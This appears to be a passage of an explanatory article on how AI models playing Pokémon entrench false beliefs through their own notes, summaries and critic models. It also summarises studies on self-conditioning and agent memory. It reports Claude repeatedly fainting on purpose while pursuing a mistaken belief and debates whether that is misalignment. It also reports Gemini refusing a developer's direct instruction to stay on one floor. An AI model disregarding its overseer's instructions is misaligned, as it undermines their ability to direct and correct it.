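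Being willing to try unlikely things is therefore useful in this game. Going in and out of a house takes only a few turns, and if the guard is still there afterwards, the player has ruled out one guess. This becomes a problem when the model treats the guess as established or keeps it too vague for one failed attempt to disprove. If the guess is that entering some house might move the guard, the player has to try every house before ruling it out, whereas a guess about a particular house takes one visit to check.

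### What the characters said

Invented or distorted instructions from game characters would be a third source of false beliefs. Few cases are documented, and no published account of these runs appears to quote both an invented line and the character's actual words. The nearest examples are in a list of Claude's mishaps at the end of *Research Notes*. Most concern the S.S. Anne, whose captain gives the player the move Cut.

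Claude spent days failing to find the S.S. Anne, partly because it misunderstood an instruction to walk "up the gangplank". It recorded the phrase correctly but took the figure of speech as a direction on the control pad, and wrote down that it should try pressing Up when it was near the ship. The player actually has to walk down to board. It is unclear from the list who gave the instruction, which may have come from a character, the critic or somewhere else.

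On the ship, Claude several times became convinced that passengers' small talk was critical for progress, and left the ship because of it. It also decided that one random character after another was the captain, and talked to them for hours at a time, looking for a secret way to make them hand over Cut. Claude also mistook another character for Misty, the leader of the Cerulean gym, and came to believe, sensibly given that error, that it was missing some critical step towards the badge.

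Claude could have made all of these mistakes without misreading the dialogue itself. It misidentified the speaker, overrated a remark or took a phrase too literally. That would fit what observers said about its abilities at the time. In an Ars Technica interview quoted in Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All*, Hershey called Claude "not particularly good at understanding what's on the screen at all", but the same article says that it excels at the text parts of the game. Hu's impression in *The Brave Wanderer* that Fable 5 misunderstood no errand, even in a game it didn't know, also suggests good reading comprehension.

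Other reports don't show where a goal came from. Futurism describes Claude repeating that it needed to find the "gatehouse" to a route. The game has gatehouses, and Claude may have heard of one from a character, remembered it from training or inferred that there ought to be one. Van der Velde writes that Claude got through the house and out of Cerulean City after dozens of hours, then jumped down a ledge back into the city to talk to a character outside the gym, whom it had almost certainly talked to before. Van der Velde doesn't record whether Claude expected the character to tell it something important.

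Invented instructions may also be underreported, because they are hard to catch. When Claude calls a table an elevator, the table stays on the screen and viewers can see what it is, but a line of dialogue disappears after a button press. If Claude writes two hours later that a sailor told it to go north, a viewer has to remember what the sailor said or search the recording to check.

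## How a guess becomes a recorded fact

A false belief begins when a model misremembers the game or misreads the screen and states the mistake on a single turn. Models make such guesses constantly, and most disappear within hours, when the harness clears old turns from the context. A guess lasts longer only if the model writes it into a summary, goal or note and later reads it back. Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 would still make a guess and treat it as true for some number of hours, whereas earlier models "would kind of go on doing that forever".

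### From "maybe" to "must"

The wording in the table below is invented, because nobody appears to have published the successive versions of one false statement from a real run. The table illustrates how Gemini's guess about the Tea could have passed through the kind of memory Zhang's harness had.

| Stage | Invented text | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on one turn | "The guard is thirsty. In some versions he wants Tea, so maybe I should look for that." | Nothing yet |
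| Goal | "Find the Tea for the guard." | "Maybe" |
| First summary | "The guard won't move until he gets the Tea. It isn't in the department store." | That the Tea came from memory, perhaps of another version |
| Reasoning after the old turns are gone | "I know I need the Tea, so it must be somewhere else in the city." | Any reason to doubt the Tea |
| Later summary | "Still need the Tea. Not in the store, the hotel or the mansion." | How many hours the search has taken |

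A guess probably loses its hedge most easily when it becomes a goal. "Find the Tea" is an instruction and doesn't claim that the Tea exists, so Gemini has no claim to check when it rereads the goal. A goal such as "Find out what the guard wants to drink" would have kept the question open, and Gemini could have settled it with a trip to the vending machine.

The summary then records the guess without its source. While the original reasoning is still in the context, Gemini can see that it was relying on its memory of "some versions". After the harness deletes that turn, the sentence about the guard looks just like one that Gemini took from dialogue. Correct memories lose their source in the same way, such as the note about Oak's Parcel that Fable 5 wrote in Hu's FireRed run before the game had mentioned the parcel.

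A short note can also leave out how much the model checked. Claude marked the burgled house in Cerulean City as explored after seeing only the front half, and the note contained no reminder that it had never seen the back.

Models also rarely write down how long something took. *Research Notes* observes that models with a notepad don't consistently record how they solved a very long puzzle, because they don't realise it took so long. Presumably they also don't realise when they have been searching for something for a long time without success. A person who had looked for the Tea all day would know it, and would probably start to have doubts about the Tea. A model that reads "Still need the Tea" can't tell from the note how long it has been looking.

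### What the surviving notes look like

Few real notes have survived in public, but in one of them a guess is still marked as a guess. Near the end of the fan-made game in *The Brave Wanderer*, Fable 5's notes listed an "Unexplored white stair top-left of plateau (to town/PokeCenter?)". The word "Unexplored" and the question mark make clear that Fable 5 had not been up the stairs and was guessing where they led.

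In the same run, Fable 5 also lost a correct guess. It had walked past a "PokeCenter-like" building about 1,500 turns earlier, but its memory apparently had not kept the location, although it had kept an idea about a staircase, correctly marked as doubtful.

In Cerulean City, Claude 3.7 mistook an ordinary house for the Pokémon Center and stored the error in a note with no such question mark. The error appears four times. Claude gave the Center's entrance as its current position, listed the building and its coordinates among its discoveries, repeated under navigation progress that it was at the entrance, and made going inside the first item of its plan. All four statements rest on one misreading of the screen, but a later reader could take them for four separate pieces of information that agree.

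In the same note, Claude treated its earlier confusion over the bike shop as settled and recorded the new mistake without expressing any doubt. It noticed the new mistake quickly only because it tried to go in. If it had planned to come back and heal later, the error could have stayed in the notes much longer.

The harness in *Research Notes* made such guesses look even more authoritative. Its programmer added a tool that let the models permanently label map coordinates, for example to record where a door led. The harness supplied these labels as text and printed them on every screenshot. This helped a little, because Claude no longer forgot that it had already seen the Pokémon Center. But occasionally a model labelled a random piece of ground as an entrance. Its guess then appeared in the same picture as coordinates from the game's memory, and could distract it for up to hundreds of actions.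 The programmer says that these errors were rare and that stern wording in the instructions discouraged them.

A confidently worded note doesn't always change what the model does, though. A viewer commenting under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reported that Claude wrote it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through an eastern barrier, but still tried the barrier again every time it saw it. The viewer attributed this to Claude never getting impatient or frustrated.

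The same viewer thought Claude was strongly drawn to places that its notes mentioned often, which is the opposite of how a player should explore a maze. In Mt. Moon, Claude once reached a ladder it had rarely got to before, then immediately decided to run back and check whether another ladder, which it had seen hundreds of times, led anywhere. If the viewer is right, Claude can return to a place because a note mentions it, even if the note rules that place out. Each failed search would then add another mention and make the next visit more likely. This is one person's impression from watching the stream, and nobody appears to have tested it by counting mentions and visits.

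### Google's account of context poisoning

Google describes context poisoning as an "especially egregious" form of the fixations that viewers saw in Gemini. It occurs when many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, contain misinformation about the state of the game. Google says this misinformation "can often take a very long time to undo", so the model can become fixated on "achieving impossible or irrelevant goals".

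Only some of these goals are hallucinated objectives, such as bringing the guard Tea in Pokémon Blue, which is impossible. A model may also achieve an irrelevant goal, like talking again to a character who has nothing new to say, without making any progress. Google also connects context poisoning with Gemini's tendency to get into loops. It says the model can ignore common sense and repeat the same incorrect statement because the misinformation is in many places.

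Google doesn't print a poisoned summary or say how long any one case lasted. It also doesn't say outright that the search for the Tea was a case of context poisoning. It introduces the Tea as an example of a mix-up between games, then says that such fixations were not limited to it. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* makes the link explicit, using the Tea to explain what happens when a hallucination gets into the goals list. That is a reasonable reading, but it makes the problem sound narrower than Google does, because Google's account includes the summary as well as the goals. Deleting a false goal would not be enough if the summary repeated it, since Gemini could read the summary a turn later and set the same goal again.

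The critic can add another copy of the false belief if its walkthrough names an item from the wrong game. If Gemini adopts that suggestion as a goal, the critic will find it among the player's goals when it reads the same context 25 turns later, with nothing to show that the suggestion was its own. The player and the critic could keep confirming the belief to each other without either having seen any evidence for it.

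Google does not describe an error passing from the main model to the critic and back, but observers saw each step. Google traces some of Gemini's fixations to the critic. *Research Notes* reports that a critic would occasionally pick up a hallucination from the main conversation, treat it as true and pass it on. *Research Notes* still considers the critic more helpful than harmful, since it often got the models out of simpler loops.

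Claude's critic checked the knowledge base for inconsistencies, outdated entries and gaps. A check for inconsistencies works well when notes contradict each other, but it would have found nothing wrong with the four statements about the Pokémon Center, which all agreed. Anthropic also said that Claude's standing instructions included a reminder not to trust its own knowledge of the game and to use the knowledge base instead. The reminder is a sensible way to prevent errors like the Tea, but it makes a false note harder to overrule, because it applies even when Claude remembers the game correctly.

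### How much difference do extra copies make?

A small calculation shows why having a false statement in several places could matter so much. The probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real run.

Gemini writes ten summaries in 1,000 turns. Suppose a false statement appears in only one place, and Gemini has a 10% chance of dropping or correcting it each time it writes a summary. The chance that the statement survives all ten summaries is then 0.9^10, or about 35%.

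Now suppose the statement is in three places, such as the summary, the goals and the critic's advice. Each copy still has a probability of 0.1 of disappearing at each summary, independently of the others. If at least one copy remains, Gemini reads it and restores the missing ones before the next summary. The statement is lost for good only if all three copies disappear at once, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 at each summary. The probability that the statement remains after ten summaries rises to 0.999^10, or about 0.99.

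| Places | Probability of complete removal at each summary | Survival after 1,000 turns | Survival after 10,000 turns | Average time until removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 35% | under 0.01% | 1,000 turns |
| 2 | 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 10,000 turns |
| 3 | 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 100,000 turns |

On these assumptions, each extra copy makes the error last ten times as long. Gemini is as likely as before to correct any single copy, but correcting just one no longer helps much.

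The weakest assumption is that the three copies disappear independently. The same model writes both the summary and the goals, so if it realises that Blue has no Tea, it may well correct every copy at once. If the copies always disappeared together, the chance of survival would fall to 0.35, the same as for a single copy. Even a 0.05 probability at each summary that Gemini notices the mistake and removes it everywhere would limit survival over ten summaries to at most about 0.60.

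Gemini is also unlikely to restore every missing copy. If it never restored any, and the three copies disappeared independently, the probability that at least one was left after ten summaries would be about 0.72. That is about twice the figure for a single copy, but well below the 0.99 for perfect restoration. Over the first 1,000 turns, the extra copies therefore account for more of the increase than restoration does. Over 10,000 turns, restoration accounts for nearly all of it, because without it the chance that any copy survived would be under 0.01 percent.

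The probability of 0.1 would also vary from one statement to another. Claude corrected its mistake about the Pokémon Center as soon as it tried the door, but no screen in Blue shows that the Tea doesn't exist. A summary is also more likely to omit a passing remark than the player's current goal, so false goals should last longer than false trivia. The probability could also fall over time, because the model has less reason to question a statement that has lost its hedge.

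The single-copy case doesn't fit Gemini's harness very well either. Summaries accumulate between compressions, so the first two still mention the Tea even if Gemini leaves it out of the third. By turn 900, the summaries alone could contain nine mentions of it. Claude's early harness comes closer to the single-copy case because it started each new conversation from one summary, although Claude also had its knowledge base.

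The critic could also change the result in either direction, because it comments forty times in 1,000 turns and each comment may expose the error or repeat it. The calculation therefore can't predict how long Gemini will believe in the Tea. But it makes Google's remark that misinformation can take a very long time to undo less surprising, since a model could correct itself quite often and still not get rid of the error.

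### How Claude's first full run ended

The most extreme reported case comes from Claude 3.7's first full run on the public stream. The viewer who described the eastern barrier writes under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* that by the end, Claude's knowledge base consisted almost entirely of falsehoods about how far it had got in the game and how to get further. Claude searched the southern wall of Cerulean City endlessly. The person running the stream commented that "some runs just are cursed" and set up a poll on whether to reset the game. The run ended with a reset, which the viewer calls a mercy killing.

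Claude sensibly looked for a way out to the south, where the next city, Vermilion, lies, but the wall has no opening. Van der Velde explains that the way out leads through a house, and that the police officer stands in front of the house until the player has helped Bill.

Engadget reports that one of Claude's more promising runs ended because Claude didn't recognise that it had to talk to Bill and got stuck in an endless loop of bad decisions. This is very probably the same run as the one with the false notes, though the ending sounds different.

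The confusion arises because the main post of *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* counts a short test as the first run and the viewer in the comments doesn't, so the viewer's numbers are one lower throughout. Anthropic abandoned the post's second run at 35,000 actions because Claude never worked out that it needed Bill. That run would be the viewer's first. In the next run, Claude got stuck in Mt. Moon and began making its own Pokémon faint to get out. The post describes Claude stuck in the cave on its third run, and Engadget also places the deliberate fainting in the third run, while the viewer places it in the second.

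The geography also fits, because Bill lives just outside Cerulean City and a player who hasn't helped him is stuck on the north side of the wall that Claude was searching. Claude had two badges when the run ended, the number a player has after beating the Cerulean gym. Engadget and the post name the step that Claude missed, and the viewer describes what Claude did instead.

The post also says that this run reached Vermilion City, which doesn't fit, because a player normally can't get there without having helped Bill. The post says its account of the ending is simplified, so the mention of Vermilion may be a mistake, or the trouble with Bill may have been more complicated than the post suggests. Engadget doesn't number the run that ended over Bill or say where Claude got stuck, so matching it to this run is an inference, although the only earlier run was the brief test, which wouldn't count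 as one of the more promising ones.

It is harder to say whether the false notes caused the failure. Even with accurate notes, Claude could have missed Bill because it didn't know that he mattered. The post describes it walking in circles, entering the same buildings and complaining that the game might be broken. A player who has run out of ideas might do the same. But notes that are wrong about progress can hide the missing step. If Claude had recorded that it had finished everything north of the city, it would have had no reason to go back there, and a gap in the southern wall would have seemed the only possibility left. The viewer doesn't quote the notes, so we can't tell from the comment whether they contained anything like that.

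Hershey replaced the knowledge base with separate text files after this run. According to *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), the harness at some stage also limited what Claude could do with its memory files, to help prevent mistakes, but later versions dropped both the limits and the critic.

Even with separate files, Claude's record of its own progress was unreliable. In the very next run, after a defeat sent it back to a Pokémon Center, Claude wrongly concluded that it had already got through Mt. Moon. The same post and Engadget both report that it then deleted all its notes on the route through the cave, which it still had to cross. A single false conclusion led to this loss, whereas in the previous run false statements had accumulated until they filled the notes.

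## How a false belief directs play and survives failure

Claude 3.7 wrongly concluded that it had got through Mt. Moon and deleted its notes. It then lost battles on purpose, at least eight times in a row, to get out of the cave, which it still had to cross. Justis Mills describes this in *the blackout strategy*, an essay written during the run.

### From a lost battle to a strategy file

The Mt. Moon cave divides Route 4 in two. A player coming from the first gym takes Route 3 to the western part of Route 4, which has a Pokémon Center and the cave entrance. The exit opens onto the eastern part, which *The Pokemon Walkthrough Project*, an online guide, describes as a short link between Mt. Moon and Cerulean City.

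Claude was reasonably far into the Mt. Moon cave when all its Pokémon fainted. The game returned it to the last Pokémon Center it had visited, on the western side of the mountain. Mills reports that Claude decided it had woken up past the mountain instead, so it added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals and deleted its notes on the cave.

If Claude had really crossed the mountain, deleting the notes would have been harmless, since a player who is done with a cave doesn't need a map of it. But Claude could have unloaded the files instead and got them back later. The deleted notes might also have helped it discover the mistake. A list of ladders and dead ends with no exit at the end would have been hard to square with "cleared". (None of the accounts quotes the deleted notes, so they may have been less useful than that.)

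Claude then looked for an open path to Cerulean City outside the cave. There isn't one on the western side, so it bumped into walls until it wandered back into Mt. Moon. It concluded that it had gone backwards by accident and needed to leave. Losing a battle reliably got it out, and Claude recorded this in a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy". Mills says it relied on this file and neglected every other document it had made.

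In the reasoning that Mills quotes, Claude said it had "already verified" the correct path to Cerulean City and, finding no direct exit from the cave, decided its best option was to "deliberately lose a battle to be transported back to the last Pokemon Center". It woke up there, celebrated, and resumed the search for the path. Mills had counted at least eight deliberate losses in a row by the time of writing, and nobody appears to have published a final count.

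The viewer MrCheeze, who also described the false notes of the previous run, wrote in the comments on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* that Claude was often making substantial progress towards the real exit when it decided to faint. A player who wanders around Mt. Moon for long enough can cross it by luck, and MrCheeze thought this was the only way this run would get through. The blackout strategy kept interrupting that wandering.

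The losses mainly wasted time, but they also cost money. Each one halved what Claude had, so eight in a row would leave 1/256 of the original sum, ignoring anything Claude won in between. A player who started with 3,000 would have about 12 left, which isn't enough for a potion.

### Where did the belief come from?

Mills traces the belief to a mistake about where Claude woke up, and sees no reason for it. MrCheeze attributes the belief to the name of the road. In this account, Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, and the game calls the road Route 4 on both sides of the mountain, so Claude thought it could reach the city from the western part, where it was.

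These accounts are compatible, and the second gives a reason that Mills couldn't find. The harness told Claude roughly where it was, and "Route 4" would have been correct both after the blackout and on the far side. A model that remembers Route 4 as the road into Cerulean could easily take the name to mean it had arrived.

Claude's "verified" path fits this explanation. It ran from Route 4 to Route 3, then to something Claude called "Route 4 (North)", and on to Cerulean City. Claude had apparently noticed that Route 4 has two stretches, but it was wrong about how to get from one to the other. A player can walk from Route 3 only to the western stretch, so following the path would have brought Claude back to the Pokémon Center where it started.

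In Mills's account, Claude believed that it had already crossed Mt. Moon, while in the other it could have believed that it never needed to, because a road went around. According to another comment in the same thread, Claude sometimes thought it could get past the mountain by staying on Route 4, a belief that doesn't require a blackout. Claude may have held both beliefs at different times, or started with one and used the other to support it. Either belief would have led Claude to search outside and treat the cave as a place to escape from. The entry "cleared Mt. Moon" shows that Claude believed at some point that it had crossed, but nobody can say which belief came first without the full log.

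In the reasoning that Mills quotes, Claude correctly expected to wake up after a blackout in the last Pokémon Center it had visited. It was wrong only about which side of the mountain that Center was on. This makes a third explanation less convincing. *on getting unstuck*, an essay published after Claude beat the game in 2026, says Claude thought a blackout might take it somewhere other than a Pokémon Center.

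### Sixty-eight hours, not seventy-eight

Published figures for Claude's time in Mt. Moon range from 68 hours to nearly 80, mostly because they describe two different runs. Julian Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* gives about 68 hours for the run with the blackout strategy, and a commenter gives 69. Mills's "a little under 3 days" agrees with both. The commenter describes wandering "the Mt. Moon area", so the total seems to include time outside the cave. At Claude's usual pace of about 250 actions an hour, 68 hours would be about 17,000 actions.

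The 78 hours are from the run before the blackout run. Mills gives a little over three days for that earlier run, and Futurism's "nearly 80" hours almost certainly refers to it too. Sources call the blackout run either the second or the third, depending on whether they count the initial test.

Claude got through the mountain ten hours faster than in the previous run, despite the blackouts. Mills took this as a sign that the new memory files helped a little overall by making exploration somewhat more efficient, even though they also preserved the blackout strategy. The difference is too small to conclude much from. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* notes that Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied widely between attempts, depending on how it happened to wander.

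### Why eight failures were weak evidence

Claude failed to find the path eight times, but neither of the two experiences it had in each cycle was good evidence against its belief that the path existed. It woke up in a Pokémon Center, which would have happened wherever the Center was. Then it failed to find the path, which a player who navigates badly may do even when the path exists.

A small calculation shows how little such failures should change a player's mind. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and Claude did not calculate anything like this. Suppose the player is 95% sure that the Center is past the mountain, with an open path to Cerulean City. That means odds of 19 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new odds:

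new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the belief is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Waking up in a Center has probability 1 whether the belief is true or false, so the odds stay at 19 to 1 however often it happens. If the player would miss a real path 80% of the time, a search fails with probability 0.8 when the belief is true and 1 when it is false, so each failure multiplies the odds by 0.8. After eight failures the odds are 19 × 0.8⁸, or about 3.2 to 1, which is a probability of 76%.

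| What the player observes, starting from 95% | Probability if the belief is true | Probability if it is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakes in a Pokémon Center, any number of times | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Fails to find the path once | 0.8 | 1 | 94% |
| Fails eight times | 0.17 | 1 | 76% |
| Fails fourteen times | 0.04 | 1 | 46% |
| Walks from the Center to Route 3 without crossing the cave | 0.01 | 1 | 16% |

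On these numbers, a player who reasoned perfectly would need fourteen failures before the belief was more likely false than true. For a better navigator, who missed a real path only 20% of the time, two failures would lower the belief's probability to 43%. So Claude's poor navigation may have made the false belief last longer, as well as getting Claude lost.

The 76% figure also assumes that the player remembers all eight failures. Claude's context window probably filled up several times during this period, and each time Claude then had only its summaries and files to go on. Claude called the path "verified" in its reasoning, and Mills mentions no record of failed searches. If the path was still marked as verified in the notes and the earlier attempts were missing, so that the player started each search at 95% again, the eighth failure would lower the belief to 94%, just as the first did.

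Claude also seems to have misjudged the evidence it had. According to Mills, it celebrated every blackout as a success for the strategy, because it had woken up in the Center it took to be past Mt. Moon. Suppose it counted each waking as slightly favourable evidence, 1.25 times as likely if the belief was true as if it was false. That would exactly cancel one failed search, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Claude could then have stayed 95% sure through any number of cycles.

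Other assumptions would make the belief last longer. The calculation treats the eight searches as independent, but a player who misreads a gap as a wall will probably misread it next time too. If every search would fail for the same reason, eight failures are no more evidence than one, and the belief stays at 94%. If the player started out 99% confident, even eight independent failures would lower its confidence only to 94%, and a player who treated "verified" as complete certainty would never revise the belief.

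Searching again was therefore a poor way to test the belief. Route 3, on the western side of the mountain, would have been a much better test. If the Center had been past Mt. Moon, Claude could hardly have walked from there to Route 3 at that stage of the game without going back through the cave. If the chance of such a walk is 1%, as in the last row of the table, one walk is far stronger evidence against the belief than eight failed searches.

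To use this test, Claude would have needed to remember which side Route 3 was on. Its "verified" path put Route 3 between two parts of Route 4 on the way to Cerulean City, so it might have walked to Route 3 and counted that as progress. Claude could also have reasoned from the game's rule that a blackout returns the player to the last Pokémon Center visited, since it had not visited one on the far side. It stated this rule correctly in its reasoning but had lost track of where it had been.

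The critic repeated the false belief for a while but, according to one viewer, later identified the loop. Claude then went through the mountain and reached Cerulean City.

### Gemini's blackouts

Gemini 2.5 Pro also used blackouts to get out of places. It would make all its Pokémon faint, which took half its money and returned it to a Pokémon Center, "instead of attempting to leave". The published description gives this as an example of what context poisoning can lead to, but doesn't identify the place, the run or the false belief that made fainting seem like a good idea.

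Without that belief, it is hard to tell how bad the strategy was. A player deep in a cave, with a weak team and little money, may reasonably let the team faint rather than spend hours looking for the way out. The blackout costs half of a small sum, and the Center heals the team for free. If Gemini wanted to leave and fainting got it out, the strategy worked, though it cost some money. Claude's blackouts also got it out of the cave, but on the side it had come from, so it lost progress it needed.

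Gemini would also have lost less time to the same mistake. A commenter on *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* says that Claude's navigation tool could reach only coordinates visible on the screen, so Claude had to find its own way through a maze each time. From mid-April 2025, Gemini could ask its pathfinding agent for a route halfway across the map, as long as it had already explored the tiles. The commenter thought Gemini could probably get back through a familiar maze in one or two turns, while Claude might take all day. If Gemini had blacked out in a half-explored cave after that date, it could have returned fairly quickly to the place where it fainted. Claude had to start again from the entrance, without the notes it had deleted.

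This makes it hard to say which model was more stubborn. The same post reports an early opinion from the programmer behind *Research Notes* that Claude gave up on hopeless, mistaken objectives faster than Gemini. Claude's eight deliberate losses don't fit that description well, but one episode can't show how the models usually behave.

In the Team Rocket Hideout, Gemini became so confused that Zhang, the developer, told it directly to stay on one floor and solve the maze there. Gemini refused and left the floor. The post doesn't explain why, so this may have been confusion rather than a false belief.

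### The argument over misalignment

Some people who saw Claude repeatedly let its team faint called this misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended. Mills says they found the behaviour ominous but doesn't quote them or give their argument.

Their worry was understandable. Claude's task was to beat the game, but it spent hours getting itself defeated on purpose. It wrote a document about how to do this, preferred that document to all its others, and celebrated when the plan worked. Bulbapedia's *Black out*, an article in a fan-written encyclopedia, compares a blackout to a "game over" screen. Anyone who saw only the button presses could reasonably conclude that Claude was trying to lose.

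Mills thinks the behaviour was funny rather than ominous, and explains it as greedy hill-climbing. In this kind of search, a program always takes whichever next step seems best. It can get stuck on top of a small hill, where every step leads down, even when a much higher hill is nearby. In Mills's view, Claude had built up a story in its notes that led it to keep doing one thing, and the results were too ambiguous to make it change course.

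Claude's stated reasons support Mills. If the Center had been past the mountain, losing a battle would have been a quick way to get back on the road to Cerulean City, and reaching the city was part of beating the game. Claude was wrong about the map, but it was pursuing the goal it had been given. It also wrote openly, in both its reasoning and its files, that it intended to lose and why. If Claude had wanted to lose for its own sake, it could have done so in any battle, but the accounts describe the strategy only in Mt. Moon, where the false belief gave it a reason to lose.

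Another of Claude's loops in Mt. Moon, reported in *on getting unstuck*, supports the same conclusion. Claude repeatedly returned to the entrance by using the move Dig, which takes the player out of a cave without any Pokémon fainting. It undid its own progress just as it did with the blackouts, but because no Pokémon were defeated, the behaviour looks merely foolish. The essay takes this case from a list that Claude Opus 4.7 compiled, so the example is weaker evidence than a viewer's report from the time.

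The comparison with hill-climbing works only if the score is Claude's own opinion of how well it was doing, which depended on the false belief. By any sensible measure of progress through the cave, each blackout set Claude back, and a program that tried to get closer to the real exit at every step would not have chosen to faint. Claude could have stayed trapped even if it had been willing to try a step that looked worse, because it would still have judged the result by the same false belief.

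Engadget interpreted the same behaviour much more kindly. It called the deliberate fainting one of Claude's "more novel solutions" for escaping from Mt. Moon, and used it as an example of the new model being better at planning and at trying something different when its assumptions proved wrong. The idea was inventive, and Claude got out of the cave each time. But Claude kept using it because it hadn't noticed that its assumption was wrong, so it is a poor example of the improvement Engadget describes.

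## Why models trust what they wrote earlier

Claude deliberately lost at least eight times while it kept looking for its "verified" path to Cerulean City. It had written the path down itself, and it trusted that note more than its failed searches. Four things could explain this kind of trust.

One explanation is that the model has no other record to check, because the harness has deleted everything except the model's notes and summaries. Another is that language models learn to produce text that fits the text before it, so errors in the context make further errors more likely. A third is that training rewards confident answers over admissions of doubt. A fourth is that a model never gets frustrated, so the fiftieth failure is no more likely to make it change course than the first.

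All four could be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The model corrects itself if the original evidence is still in its context | Errors spread even though the harness has deleted nothing |
| Continuation | Wrong text in the context makes later text worse, even with the right information beside it | Accuracy stays the same however many earlier statements were wrong |
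| Guessing | The model states doubtful things as facts, and hedges more if wrong answers cost points | The model hedges well but still acts on false notes |
| Patience | The model repeats a failed attempt just as readily when its notes list fifty failures | The model gives up sooner when its notes count the failures |

### A player with nothing but notes

The viewer who described Opus 4.5's search for the elevator compares Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories and constantly writes notes to keep track of life. In the viewer's experience, a good note let Claude play almost like a human, but one false assumption in a note could hold it up for days.

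If the comparison is right, trusting the notes is reasonable. Someone who remembers nothing of yesterday has to believe most of yesterday's notes or start from nothing every morning. Claude was in that position once its screenshots of Mt. Moon were gone. It could doubt the entry "cleared Mt. Moon", but it had no older record to check it against.

The comparison with amnesia works less well for the moment when Claude wrote the entry, because it had just lost a battle inside the cave and at least some of those turns were probably still in its context. Besides losing information, Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently failed to use information it still had. The same viewer thought the model showed little sign of recalling anything more than a few messages old, even when much of it was still in context, and rarely seemed to read its own notes.

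Livestream viewers can't see exactly what is in the model's context at any moment, so they can't easily tell how much of this is due to lost evidence. A proper test of the memory explanation requires a task in which all the evidence stays in the model's context.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues designed such a task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary, the earlier words and the earlier totals stayed in the context. In the main tests, the researchers used Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of open models, and told them to answer without reasoning first.

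All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50% (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 69), so its accuracy must have dropped as the task went on.

The drop could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even after a history with no errors, the models did worse than at the start, so length alone caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

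Large models had this problem too. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but got worse as the share of errors in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, so they also learn to answer badly from their own bad answers.

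The memory explanation can't account for this, because the models were given everything they needed. But the experiment doesn't quite reproduce Claude's reliance on its notes. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the falling accuracy consists of new mistakes. Claude, by contrast, kept relying on a single false statement, "Cleared Mt. Moon". A closer test would insert one false fact and count how often the model repeats it.

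Letting the models think first also changed the results. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which were trained through reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to reason before they answer, kept their accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The researchers think this training may have made the models prioritize getting the task right over continuing the text. They also suggest that the models may reason about each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context.

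Gemini 2.5 Pro also thinks before it answers, and Claude wrote out its reasoning before every action, but this may not help them as it helped Qwen3 if the evidence they need is gone. A model doing the adding task can safely ignore its old totals because it still has the words and the dictionary. Claude could not work out from scratch whether it had crossed Mt. Moon if its notes were the only record of the crossing.

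Gemma3 12B also stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context. They point out that this suits adding, where the model needs only the last total and the next number. A Pokémon harness clears old turns too, but it keeps a summary of them. If the summary contains a false conclusion, that conclusion stays in the context after the evidence has been removed.

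Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read another team's descriptions of how agents had failed in three existing tests. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, as the Pokémon players do. They estimate that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played as text, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. One kind of failure they counted was an agent misjudging its progress because of its own earlier output, and "cleared Mt. Moon" seems to fit that description. They warn that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

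### Wrong examples in an agent's memory

Claude's notes lasted much longer than one conversation. Two other experiments come closer to this setup, because their agents stored text from earlier tasks and read some of it back before starting a new one.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar tasks and their solutions from its memory. The more an old task resembled the new one, the more the agent's solution resembled the old solution. The researchers call this experience-following, and they also found it with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

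Copying old solutions is useful if they are right. The researchers compared four rules for what an agent should store.

| What the agent stores | Health records, % correct | Driving, % successful | Network attacks, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original examples | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Everything it does | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Work that a model judges good | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
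| Work that matches the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

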